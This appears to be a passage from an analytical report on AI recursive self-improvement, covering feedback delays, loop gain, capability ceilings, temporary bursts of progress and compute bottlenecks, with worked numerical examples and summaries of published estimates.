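This example applies this to a brake on AI research, using invented numbers. A committee wants AI progress to keep to a set pace. It cuts a laboratory's chips when reported progress is above that pace and restores them when it is below. The committee's correction strength is 2 a year, so it responds to a reported excess of ten points by reducing the pace of progress at a rate of twenty points a year. When the committee starts work, progress has been ten points too fast for some time.

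If the reports are six months old, kτ is 1. The excess of ten points becomes a shortfall of five, then an excess of about two, and the pace settles. If the reports are a year old, kτ is 2. When the pace reaches the target, the committee is still reading about the old excess and keeps cutting, so the excess of ten becomes a shortfall of fifteen and then an excess of about twenty-one. A weaker correction would help, because with year-old reports the swings die away for any k below 1.57. In reality the swings would not grow forever, because a committee cannot take away more chips than the laboratory has.

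Forethought's report on R&D automation describes a similar pattern. Public reactions to AI might alternate between putting up barriers when progress seems too fast and removing them when it seems too slow, much as governments imposed and lifted lockdowns during COVID. Forethought suggests that this might hold AI progress close to steady exponential growth. Under the delay equation, this also requires that the reactions not be too strong given how old the information behind them is.

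Some test results arrive within days and others take months, so real information has a mixture of ages. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009) proves that a mixture of delays is stable whenever a single delay equal to their average would be. Comparing the average age of the reports with π/2 is therefore a cautious check for stability.

### Training time as an obstacle

A fixed delay rules out an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, where progress becomes infinite in a finite time. Under Burtsev's full equation, progress during any half-year depends on the boost from models whose capability was already settled, so it is finite. Infinite progress would take infinitely many passes through the loop, which fit into a finite time only if the passes keep getting shorter. Progress can still accelerate a great deal with a fixed delay.

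Forethought's note on retraining examines whether the months needed to train each new model would stop progress from accelerating once AI does all the research. It divides producing a better model into two steps, improving the software and then training. Its rough median estimate is that software must double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. For the whole cycle to run twice as fast, however, training must also take half as long. The laboratory can use one further doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time. The cycle's pace then doubles after six software doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20 percent longer.

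Retraining matters more if acceleration would otherwise be very fast. If software had to double only once for the pace of software progress to double without retraining, it would have to double twice with retraining.

A spreadsheet model in the same note gives a much larger delay. It starts with software improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025, while a training run still takes 100 days. For one typical choice of settings, the model reaches infinity after 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it. If the first run takes 30 days, the time with retraining falls to 10 months. The smaller estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their training runs as progress speeds up, while the spreadsheet assumes that full automation arrives before they have done so. Some of the slowdown in the spreadsheet may also come from compute, because the version with retraining uses only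 half its chips to look for better algorithms.

A later simulation, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), found that adjusting for retraining time had almost no effect. The chance of fitting at least three years of AI progress into one year was 57 percent with the adjustment and 56 percent without it. But both versions start from an estimate of the initial pace that already allows for training time, so the comparison tests only how retraining changes the later acceleration. It also assumes that training runs can keep getting shorter.

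Forethought's report on R&D automation describes several ways around this delay. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a laboratory could make its runs a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. It could also improve an existing model through better prompts, short fine-tuning runs or better scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. If half of the gain in the worked example fed back into research this way after one month, and the other half still took six, the growth rate would rise from 0.43 to 0.56, about the same increase as from doubling the speed of research.

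According to the report, training runs could approach zero duration as long as each is somewhat shorter than the last. This is true only if the reductions don't shrink so quickly that run lengths level off above zero. An explosion also requires the total length of all the runs to be finite. As with the doubling times in Ord's example, run lengths can approach zero while their total grows without limit.

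Shortcuts may also lower the loop gain. Forethought acknowledges that improvements made on top of an unchanged base model might run into strongly diminishing returns. Suppose a laboratory relied entirely on such shortcuts, and this cut its delay to one month but also reduced R from 1.5 to 1.1. Its leads would grow at 0.17 a year, well below the 0.43 it had with the longer delay.

Companies have historically used efficiency gains to build better models rather than to finish training sooner. Epoch AI found that training runs for notable models, excluding fine-tuned models, have lengthened by a factor of 1.2 a year since 2010. That trend reflects what developers preferred when progress was slower. The length of a run is partly a choice, and faster progress gives developers a reason to choose shorter runs, because a model that takes too long to train may be out of date by the time it is finished.

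### Release intervals in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have been releasing new versions about every one to four months, according to release dates collected by Epoch AI. OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026, with gaps of 98, 28, 56, 28 and 49 days between versions. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to Opus 4.8 in May 2026, with gaps of 75, 111, 73, 70 and 42 days. In March 2025, Forethought put the usual gap between frontier models at one to two years, but it was probably counting larger steps. A new version is not necessarily more capable. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale, GPT-5.1 scored 149.8 and GPT-5 scored 150.0.

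SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) tries to avoid this problem by counting only major versions. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's annual rate had roughly tripled to six releases, and OpenAI's had more than doubled to five. Google's rate had been flat until a burst of releases in 2026, DeepSeek's was steady and Meta's had fallen to zero. SwiftAlerts warns that more funding, better management or a decision to release more often could produce the same pattern as AI self-improvement.

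The lead on the ECI has also changed quickly. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, it has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. These figures are weak evidence about any one company's development cycle, because five companies that each released one model a year, at evenly spaced dates, could change the lead every ten weeks.

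Even within a single company, the feedback delay can differ from the interval between releases. A car factory can finish a car every minute although each car takes a day to build, because it works on many at once. Likewise, an AI company can release a model every two months while each improvement takes nine months to get from first experiment to daily use. The delay could also be shorter than the release dates suggest, since staff often use a model before the public does.

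To measure the delay τ, a company would need to record when it made an improvement and when a model containing that improvement began to speed up its research. In the worked example with R = 1.5 and vh = 2, shortening the delay from six months to two would raise the growth rate from 0.43 to 0.68 a year.

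## Harder research and temporary bursts of progress

A loop gain above 1 can fall below 1 as capability advances. Progress then speeds up for a while before slowing again, but the laboratory keeps the capability it gained.

### A ceiling on capability

Burtsev models this with a ceiling. Let x be capability and X the highest level that the current approach to AI can reach. The ease of the remaining problems, one of the three factors in Burtsev's equation for the speed of progress, becomes

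ease = (1 − x/X)²

The same effort produces 25 percent as much progress halfway to the ceiling as it did at the start, and only 4 percent as much at 80 percent of the way. Burtsev chose the exponent of 2, and a larger one would make research get harder more quickly.

Research hardening h is the proportional rate at which ease falls as x rises, so here

h = 2/(X − x)

If X is 1, hardening is 2 at the start, 4 at the halfway point, 10 at 0.8 and 200 at 0.99, and it grows without limit near the ceiling. So if the recursive gain g stays below some fixed value, however large, the loop gain R = g/h must approach zero.

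The loop gain is exactly 1 when X − x = 2/g, so a loop magnifies small leads only while the remaining distance to the ceiling is greater than 2/g. With g = 6, that distance is a third of the scale, so the loop gain falls below 1 two thirds of the way to the ceiling. With g = 15, it falls below 1 at 87 percent of the way. A larger g makes the burst longer and faster but can't make it permanent.

### Four scenarios

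Burtsev ran four scenarios with this ceiling. They differ only in how strong the recursive gain would be if pass-through were complete. In all of them, pass-through starts at 0.5 and rises towards 1 as capability grows, and the feedback delay is half a year.

Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a chosen set of economic or scientific tasks, at 0.5 on the scale. Artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning much better performance on the same tasks, is at 0.8. Without feedback, AI reaches 0.5 after 24 years, in 2050, a date Burtsev took from the broad range of expert surveys.

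| Scenario | Gain at full pass-through | Highest R | Years to AGI | Years to ASI | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 96.0 | 72.0 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 74.1 | 52.8 |
| Weakly above the threshold | 3 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 24.7 | 11.8 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 11.1 | 2.7 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 4.95 | 0.45 |

In the scenario with a gain of 3, the loop gain passes 1 when capability reaches about 0.11, peaks at 1.06 and is back below 1 by about 0.30, well short of AGI. The gap between the AGI and ASI marks still shrinks from 72 years to 12, even though the loop gain is below 1 throughout. AI has made research about 3.6 times as productive by the AGI mark and about nine times as productive by the ASI mark. That isn't enough to offset the harder problems, so progress slows, but from a much higher speed.

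The last scenario is the only one in which AI passes both marks while R is above 1. With a gain of 6, R falls back below 1 between the two marks.

These are illustrations, not forecasts, because nobody has direct estimates of the gain, the shape of the ceiling or how quickly pass-through rises. The results also depend heavily on where the ceiling is. Raising X from 1 to 2, with the two marks unchanged, would shorten the gap without feedback from 72 years to 16. Much of the contrast in the table comes from placing ASI close to the ceiling, where unaided research has almost stopped.

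### Growth spurts

A burst of progress can also end because AI improves only part of the work. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt" and describe two ways it can end.

In the first, a part that AI does not improve comes to dominate. Suppose that training a model takes two processes whose compute costs add up. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, overall efficiency A is given by

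1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

AI helps improve only the second process. In the invented example below, that process starts by using 90 of every 100 units of compute. Each one percent gain in overall efficiency speeds up discoveries about the process by one percent, and its research hardening is 0.5.

| Gain in the process AI improves | Compute it uses | Compute the other uses | Gain in overall efficiency | Loop gain R | Growth rate of overall efficiency (start = 1) |
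|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 90 | 10 | None yet | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 3-fold | 30 | 10 | 2.5-fold | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 9-fold | 10 | 10 | 5-fold | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 90-fold | 1 | 10 | 9.1-fold | 0.18 | 0.1 |

At the start, a one percent improvement in the second process saves 0.9 percent of all the compute. After a ninefold gain it saves only half a percent, and after a ninetyfold gain less than a tenth of a percent. The loop gain falls because each further improvement in the second process adds less to overall efficiency. However good that process becomes, total compute can never fall below 10 units, so the spurt can increase overall efficiency by at most a factor of ten.

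Overall progress is fastest after the threefold gain, when R is still 1.5. Discoveries about the second process keep coming faster until R reaches 1, but each saves a smaller share of the total. A laboratory that tracked only its AI's work would therefore see acceleration for some time after the successor models began improving more slowly. The spurt can resume if AI learns to improve the other process too.

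Second, the part that AI improves may have little room left for improvement. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If kernels already reach 50 percent of the chip's possible speed, they can become at most twice as fast. When algorithmic efficiency is tripling every year, one doubling is worth about seven and a half months of progress. Other algorithms have improved by factors of hundreds or thousands and may still have much room to improve.

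Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new architectures, which take a lot of resources to test. The areas where results are easiest to check may not have the most room for improvement, so there is good reason to expect some early bursts of progress to fade.

### How far a burst might go

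Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates fully automated research with a ceiling on software progress. The simulations begin when a company can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and the number of chips stays fixed from then on. Loop gain falls by the same amount each time software doubles, reaching zero at the ceiling.

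| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Loop gain R at the start | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in tenfold gains in training efficiency | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Doublings of research speed from one doubling of parallel researchers | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With the median inputs, R starts at 1.2 and falls to 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. Progress therefore accelerates for slightly less than two tenfold gains, then slows over the remaining nine or so. If R starts at 3.6, progress accelerates for almost three quarters of the distance. If R starts at 0.4, progress slows immediately, although it begins well above today's pace.

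The chance of fitting three years of AI progress into one year is 57 percent, and the chance of fitting in ten years of progress is 18 percent. For four months, the chances are 41 percent and 12 percent. A "year of progress" here includes gains from using more chips. Forethought attributes half of recent progress to those gains, so software alone would need to improve by six years' worth to produce three years of progress.

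Most of the one-year result comes from the initial speed-up. If software progress jumped when full automation began and then held a constant pace, with no further feedback, three years of progress in one would require at least a sixfold jump. Under Forethought's inputs, the chance of such a jump is 60 percent, almost the same as the full simulation's estimate for three years of progress in one. Feedback matters more over shorter periods. At a constant pace, the chance of three years' progress in four months would be 21 percent, about half the simulated figure. The one-year estimate could therefore hold even if R does not exceed 1, but it depends on a large initial speed-up even if R is high.

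The median loop gain of 1.2 is adjusted from an estimate by Epoch AI that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers. Forethought raises this figure to 4 to allow for more capable models and for improvements made after the main training run. It then lowers it to 1.7, because the simulation adds no chips, and to 1.2, because returns should worsen before full automation arrives. Several of these adjustments are rough judgments, and different judgments could easily put the median below 1.

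The ceiling is even more of a guess. Forethought supposes that training the first fully automated researcher will take about 10²⁸ arithmetic operations, compared with about 10²⁴ for a human lifetime of learning. That leaves room for a ten-thousandfold gain, give or take a factor of a hundred, before AI learns as efficiently as people do. Better data and learning methods might then add another four to ten orders of magnitude, because people spend little of their lives studying AI and evolution was limited to slow cells. By comparison, the largest gain Forethought cites from Epoch AI's records is a hundredfold over three years. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, whom Forethought cites as sceptics, doubt that an explosion would last for more than one tenfold gain.

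Forethought also acknowledges that R might not decline steadily. Returns might hold up until software is within a factor of ten of its limits, or worsen much earlier if further improvements need enormous experiments. It regards its analysis as a back-of-the-envelope calculation. The conclusion it considers most meaningful is that progress averaged over a year could easily be three times as fast as now and might be ten times as fast, but won't be thirty times as fast without a fundamentally new approach to AI.

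### The case for strong diminishing returns

Other writers think research gets harder so quickly that the loop is far below the threshold. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, which would put R between 0.1 and 0.2. The multiplier discussed earlier, 1/(1 − R), would then be between 1.11 and 1.25, so feedback would add at most a quarter to the growth that comes from more people and chips. Naam still expects AI to improve faster than almost any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he may be doing the same.

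The economist Noah Smith summarises Naam's reasons in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026). According to OpenAI's data, AI can automate only short stretches of research. Each gain in capability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more compute and money. In September 2026, Naam also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

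Later evidence has undermined that last point. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR dated the acceleration to late 2025 and ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. METR attributed a large share of the acceleration to AI, which suggests that feedback already matters a good deal. This doesn't show that R is above 1, because a temporary burst of progress would look the same at this stage, as would a loop that is still below the threshold but getting stronger.

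Smith also describes work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who accept that progress has accelerated but find that each unit of it takes more resources than the last. They estimate an economic model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The rise in resources per unit is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because speeding up research can cause it even when the problems are no harder. If doubling the research effort makes progress only 1.5 times as fast, as in the earlier example, each unit of progress takes a third more effort. Nearly everyone in this debate already accepts that ideas get harder to find, but they disagree about whether AI's help grows faster than the difficulty.

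Lambert argues that recursive self-improvement requires a closed loop in which each model brings a bigger improvement than the last, with no loss of efficiency. Because of friction, he instead expects "lossy self-improvement", in which models become central to AI development but extra agents and compute bring more and more repetition and waste. He also cites the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

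Lambert's most concrete point is that the research AI can automate is too narrow. Agents are good at improving a single measure, such as a model's error in predicting text, but the best human researchers make many ideas work together without making the model worse for other uses. Lambert estimates that over 90 percent of the difficulty in post-training, the tuning that follows a model's main training run, lies in the last one to three percent of performance. If so, AI could do most of the visible work and still leave most of the difficulty to people, similar to the example with two processes.

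Requiring the loop to lose no efficiency is too strict, though. Suppose AI could raise research productivity with a gain of 1.2, but testing and integration waste half of this. The remaining gain of 0.6 still exceeds a hardening of 0.5, so the loop stays above the threshold. Friction stops the acceleration only if it is large enough, or grows quickly enough, to bring the gain below the hardening. Lambert gives good reasons to expect friction to grow but doesn't estimate by how much.

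Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty (2026) formalise a related worry in an "apple-picking model" of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite it as some of the best evidence against acceleration because it captures a common observation that AI working alone on an algorithm may soon run into diminishing returns. The effect on the research loop depends on the next AI model. If it is only faster, it will use up the easy improvements (the apples on the low branches) sooner and then have none left to find, but if it can also solve harder problems, it can reach apples on higher branches.

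The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Smith quotes for the opposing view, thinks that many easy advances remain. Patel compares AI research with mathematics, where models went from unreliable addition in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. In both fields, Patel argues, AI can check its answers, practise thousands of times and persistently combine ideas from neighbouring areas. The comparison is strongest for the parts of AI research that resemble a well-posed problem, so it is a weaker answer to Lambert, who argues that much of the work does not. Even if many easy advances remain, that does not settle how long the burst would last, because faster research would use them up sooner.

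### Which axes to use

Whether AI research seems to have strong or weak returns depends partly on the scale of the graph's compute axis. Scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rise in nearly a straight line against the logarithm of training compute. In the data Cunningham and colleagues use, ten times the compute adds about 15 points. On a linear compute axis, the same data form a curve that flattens sharply, which looks like strongly diminishing returns.

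But the ECI has no natural unit. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the score, so each extra point multiplies capability by about 2.7. On that scale, ten times the compute makes a model about three million times as capable, and the returns look explosive. Both graphs describe the same models, and the loop gain is the same on either scale, as in the earlier example with squared scores. A graph of scores against compute covers only one link in the loop, so it cannot show whether R is above or below 1.

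This weakens the argument from exponentially growing resources. A steady rise in ECI scores requires exponential growth in effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. But a loop with R = 1 produces exponential growth in efficiency with no additional staff or chips, and that growth would appear as a straight line on the ECI. Lambert's prediction that progress will look "more linear than exponential" could therefore come true in a loop exactly at the threshold. The argument works only if the exponential growth must come from outside the loop, through ever larger budgets.

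Scores on an individual benchmark can also be a poor guide to how fast AI is improving. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* points out that test designers aim for questions that current models mostly fail, and make the test hard enough that models won't master it too soon. Scores then have to flatten as they approach 100 percent. The commenter expects such curves to look much the same however fast AI improves. An index that combines many tests suffers less from this, because newer tests can measure progress after models master the older ones.

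### When a new method moves the ceiling

Burtsev treats the ceiling as a limit of the current approach, which a new architecture, training method or theory could raise. In the scenario with a gain of 3, the loop gain R has fallen to about 0.75 by the AGI mark. If a discovery at that point raised the ceiling from 1 to 1.5, the remaining room for improvement would double and R would jump to 1.5. A second burst would follow and last until capability reached about 0.83. AI progress could consist of several such bursts, with slower periods between them.

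For R to stay above 1 without interruption, the ceiling would have to rise at least as fast as capability does. If only people can find new methods, the ceiling rises at the pace of human discovery, and a faster loop only reaches it sooner. If AI can find them itself, each burst helps bring about the next. Cunningham and colleagues think it plausible that AI agents will make steady gains on benchmarks while remaining worse at major breakthroughs. They add that a narrow system might still stumble on one, such as an algorithm that learns from very little data and keeps updating the model while people use it.

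The same distinction appears on a smaller scale in coding agents that rewrite their own tools. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that such an agent runs into diminishing returns if quality has an upper limit and the set of changes the agent can reach stays fixed. It can escape them only if that set keeps expanding. For example, if some tests fail at random, the agent can't tell whether its changes work. If it writes a script that fixes this, every later round can check changes that were previously out of reach, even though the underlying model hasn't changed. A developer therefore can't conclude from frozen weights alone that the process will level off.

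A single large improvement isn't evidence that the set of improvements an agent can reach is expanding, since the agent may have found the best one already within its reach. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an experimental study of agents that rewrite themselves, sets a stricter standard. One run must produce several successive record-holders, each tested on the same budget so that extra compute cannot account for the gain. The improvements must also carry over to tasks that weren't used to select them, and the agents must compete with a strong human-designed agent. Even a run that meets this standard could be nearing a ceiling if the same research effort produces a smaller gain with each new record.

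## Computing power as a brake

A laboratory with plenty of good ideas left can still progress slowly because it is short of chips. This shortage can affect the feedback loop in three ways.

Too little compute for experiments lowers the recursive gain, because the laboratory can't test everything that a better model proposes. The cost of running AI researchers limits how many can work at once. A laboratory may also know how to build a more capable model but lack the hardware to train or run it.

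### What a hundredfold rise in AI labour buys

The effect of scarce experiment compute depends on whether extra researchers can make up for missing chips. They might do so by designing experiments more carefully or dropping bad ideas sooner. But sceptics point out that someone eventually has to test an idea, and good tests take a lot of compute.

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES). If E is experiment compute, L is research labour (human and AI) and F is the research effort they produce together, then

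F = [a × E^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute. The exponent ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ, where σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by one percent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that wants the same research effort at the lowest cost will raise its ratio of compute to labour by σ percent. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements, like cars and drivers, if it is below 1.

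In this example, a = 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, so F also starts at 1. AI then raises labour a hundredfold while compute stays fixed.

With σ = 2, the inputs are substitutes and ρ is 0.5. Research effort becomes (0.5 + 0.5 × 10)², or about 30.

With σ = 0.5, researchers and computing power are complements and ρ is −1. If the number of researchers grows 100-fold while computing power stays fixed, research effort rises from 1 to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/100), or 1.98. Infinitely many researchers would raise it only to 2.

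| σ | ρ | Research effort with 100 times the labour | With 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 6.0 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 316 | None |
| 2 | 0.5 | 30 | 25,000 | None |

At σ = 1 the formula becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, E^a × L^(1−a). This function has no ceiling, but increasing labour alone still gives a much smaller return than increasing labour and compute together.

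A laboratory can't solve the problem by moving chips from final training runs to experiments. OpenAI's final runs took only about a tenth of its research and development compute in 2024, so giving them up would have raised experiment compute by 11 percent. Cunningham and colleagues cite similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

### From research effort to loop gain

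The table describes speed, but acceleration depends on how much research effort rises with each further one percent of labour. Call that response s. With F in place of L, the Jones equation becomes

dA/dt = c × F^λ × A^(1−β)

When AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, labour grows in proportion to A. The recursive gain is then s × λ, and the loop gain is

R = s × λ/β

The earlier formula for full automation, R = λ/β, is the special case in which s is 1 and experiment compute doesn't matter.

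In every row of the table, s starts at 0.5. As labour grows, s rises towards 1 if the inputs are substitutes, stays at 0.5 if σ = 1, and falls towards zero if they are complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the conditions for an explosion from this long-run behaviour. λ must exceed β if the inputs are substitutes, and the smaller quantity (1 − a) × λ must exceed β if σ = 1. If the inputs are complements, β must be negative, which means that discoveries get easier as algorithms improve. A fixed staff of humans could set off an explosion in that case without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

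If labour and computing power are complements, acceleration can end long before research effort nears its ceiling. Suppose that σ is 0.83 and λ/β is 4, a generous value. R starts at 2 and falls to 1, the point where acceleration ends, once labour has grown about 240-fold. Research effort is then only 7.6 times its starting level, although its ceiling is 32 times that level. Because the problems have also become harder, the growth rate of A never quite doubles, even if λ is 1.

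Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate the size of the effect when σ = 1. If companies minimise their costs in competitive markets, compute's share of the research budget equals a. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about two thirds, so s is about one third and the effective returns to research fall by about two thirds. Their figures for OpenAI's growth after late 2022 imply a λ/β of about 0.96 before this correction and 0.32 after it. Their other estimates, based on counts of research papers, have central values above 1 before the correction and below 1 after it.

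The threefold cut depends on the assumption about budgets. A company that buys chips now because it expects to need them later will spend more on compute than its current research justifies, and the estimate of a will be too high.

### Evidence from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ directly from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Using 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, they compared compute per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of compute. If compute per employee rises by more than one percent for each one percent rise in that ratio, σ is above 1.

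The baseline version gives an elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power of σ = 2.58. At that value, a hundredfold rise in labour would multiply research effort by about 35, with no extra chips.

The second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, a test that would have been informative a few years ago may reveal little about them, so each useful experiment needs more compute. This version gives σ = −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments also rises.

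Over the period, compute took a growing share of research spending and wages a shrinking one. One of the two versions uses the price of raw compute, which was falling. Companies that devote more of their budget to something as it gets cheaper are probably using it to replace something else, so compute looks like a substitute for labour. The other version uses the price of a near-frontier experiment, which was rising because models grew faster than chip prices fell. Companies that devote more of their budget to something as it gets more expensive probably can't do without it, so experiments look like a complement to labour.

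Chance is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Even with Whitfill and Wu's allowance for errors in the data, a rough 95 percent range for the baseline estimate stays above 1.3, while the range for the second version, which adjusts for the size of frontier models, stays below about 0.7. If raw compute were the right input, that adjustment should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. This favours the second version, although the baseline has better data.

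Neither has good data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that each laboratory could run the same number of near-frontier experiments every year, so the second version has to estimate the effect of a quantity that never changes in the data. They acknowledge that this could make its result badly wrong. The assumed ratio is also hard to reconcile with the estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final runs that year, though the definitions differ. Assuming the wrong ratio would not matter if the true ratio were constant, but nobody knows whether it was.

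### The case that the brake comes late

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that compute probably won't slow an explosion until its late stages. Davidson was answering researchers at Epoch AI, who had pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for σ in American manufacturing. That value would cap software progress at about six times its current speed. Estimates from across the economy imply caps between 2 and 100 times the current speed.

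Davidson doubts that such estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas automation could raise it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising every researcher at a company to the level of its best researcher would make progress six times as fast.

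When one input becomes abundant, companies also gradually find production methods that use more of it, so estimates of σ are higher over long periods. Fast AI researchers might reorganise a laboratory within days or weeks. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early, or work on scaffolding and other improvements that need few chips, and only one of these approaches would have to work.

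Davidson's main reason for a high σ, however, is a thought experiment in which a laboratory receives an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers today but keeps its current chips. Davidson finds it implausible that software progress would speed up less than tenfold and thinks the speed-up would probably be more than 30-fold, which puts σ between 0.83 and 1. This is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, and a sceptic can give a lower number.

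According to Forethought, the exact value within that range matters little until AI labour has grown about 100,000-fold. The production function suggests it matters sooner. With a thousand times the labour, research effort is 32 at σ = 1 but only 10 at σ = 0.83. As the example with λ/β = 4 showed, acceleration can stop after an increase of a few hundredfold. Davidson's argument is therefore stronger evidence that research could become very fast than that it would keep accelerating. Davidson tentatively estimates a 10 to 40 percent chance that software progress alone could raise effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year.

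Another of Davidson's arguments would remove the brake altogether. Research depends on the number of experiments rather than the amount of compute, and when algorithmic efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Experiments and AI labour would then both grow in proportion to A, so research effort would too, whatever the value of σ, and the loop gain would return to λ/β.

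Better algorithms can make up for limited computing power only if experiments at a fixed capability remain useful. If research needs experiments near the size of the latest models, better algorithms don't increase the number a laboratory can run with the same computing power, because they make the frontier model and the experiment more capable by the same factor.

Davidson replies that researchers may be able to learn from ever smaller experiments. Davidson also points out that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell over the past decade. If those experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. This argument assumes that the measured progress came from new discoveries, but some of it may have come from larger training runs.

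### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the source of these gains by training small models with and without particular improvements. Together, the changes they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped. Even with generous allowances for untested methods, the total gain at small scale was less than a hundredfold.

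They found most of the missing gains at larger scales. The biggest came from replacing the LSTM, an older kind of neural network that reads text one piece at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach a modest level of performance, and a twenty-ninth to reach a higher one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage of an early Transformer grows to 352-fold. A better rule for dividing compute between model size and training data adds a factor of 3.7, which also depends on scale.

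These two changes account for 88 percent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. The estimate extrapolates far beyond the scaling tests, whose largest models had 29 million parameters. The reconstructed total of 3,360 is also well short of 22,000, and the study leaves out newer methods such as reinforcement learning. Still, the two changes account for most of the gains even when the assumed difference in scaling between LSTMs and Transformers varies by 25 percent.

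If most gains depend on scale, growth in compute can look like algorithmic progress. Suppose a company trains the same kind of modern Transformer every year with a steadily growing budget and discovers nothing new. Its algorithmic efficiency appears to rise by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, Gundlach and colleagues calculate, but doesn't rise when measured against a standard Transformer. Estimates of λ/β that rely on past growth in A could therefore be too high for a laboratory with a fixed number of chips. The same effect could explain the missing slowdown in Davidson's argument, because larger budgets would have kept raising measured progress even if discoveries had become rarer.

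Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show what could happen if compute stopped growing. In their formula, capability equals T × min(A, T), where T is training compute, A is the level of the algorithms, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. With T fixed at 100, raising A from 20 to 40 doubles capability from 2,000 to 4,000. Capability reaches 10,000 when A reaches 100, and better algorithms then add nothing until the laboratory gets more chips.

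Fixed compute would also make some discoveries harder to recognise. An algorithm that is excellent at scale may look mediocre in a small test, or even worse than the method it should replace. A laboratory that relies on small experiments might discard it.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that companies may have found algorithms that suit large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. This is less discouraging for a laboratory short of chips, because companies with fixed compute would have a reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic researchers already do to some extent. There is little historical evidence of how well this would work, because no leading AI company has had to try it for long.

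For reasons like these, Ho and Whitfill argue that more analysis of existing data will settle little and that the field needs experiments. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. Another would test how often algorithms that win in small runs also win in large ones, though few organisations can afford the large runs. Cunningham and colleagues suggest cheaper alternatives. A company could give random compute budgets to AI agents instead of human teams, or ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

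### The cost of AI researchers

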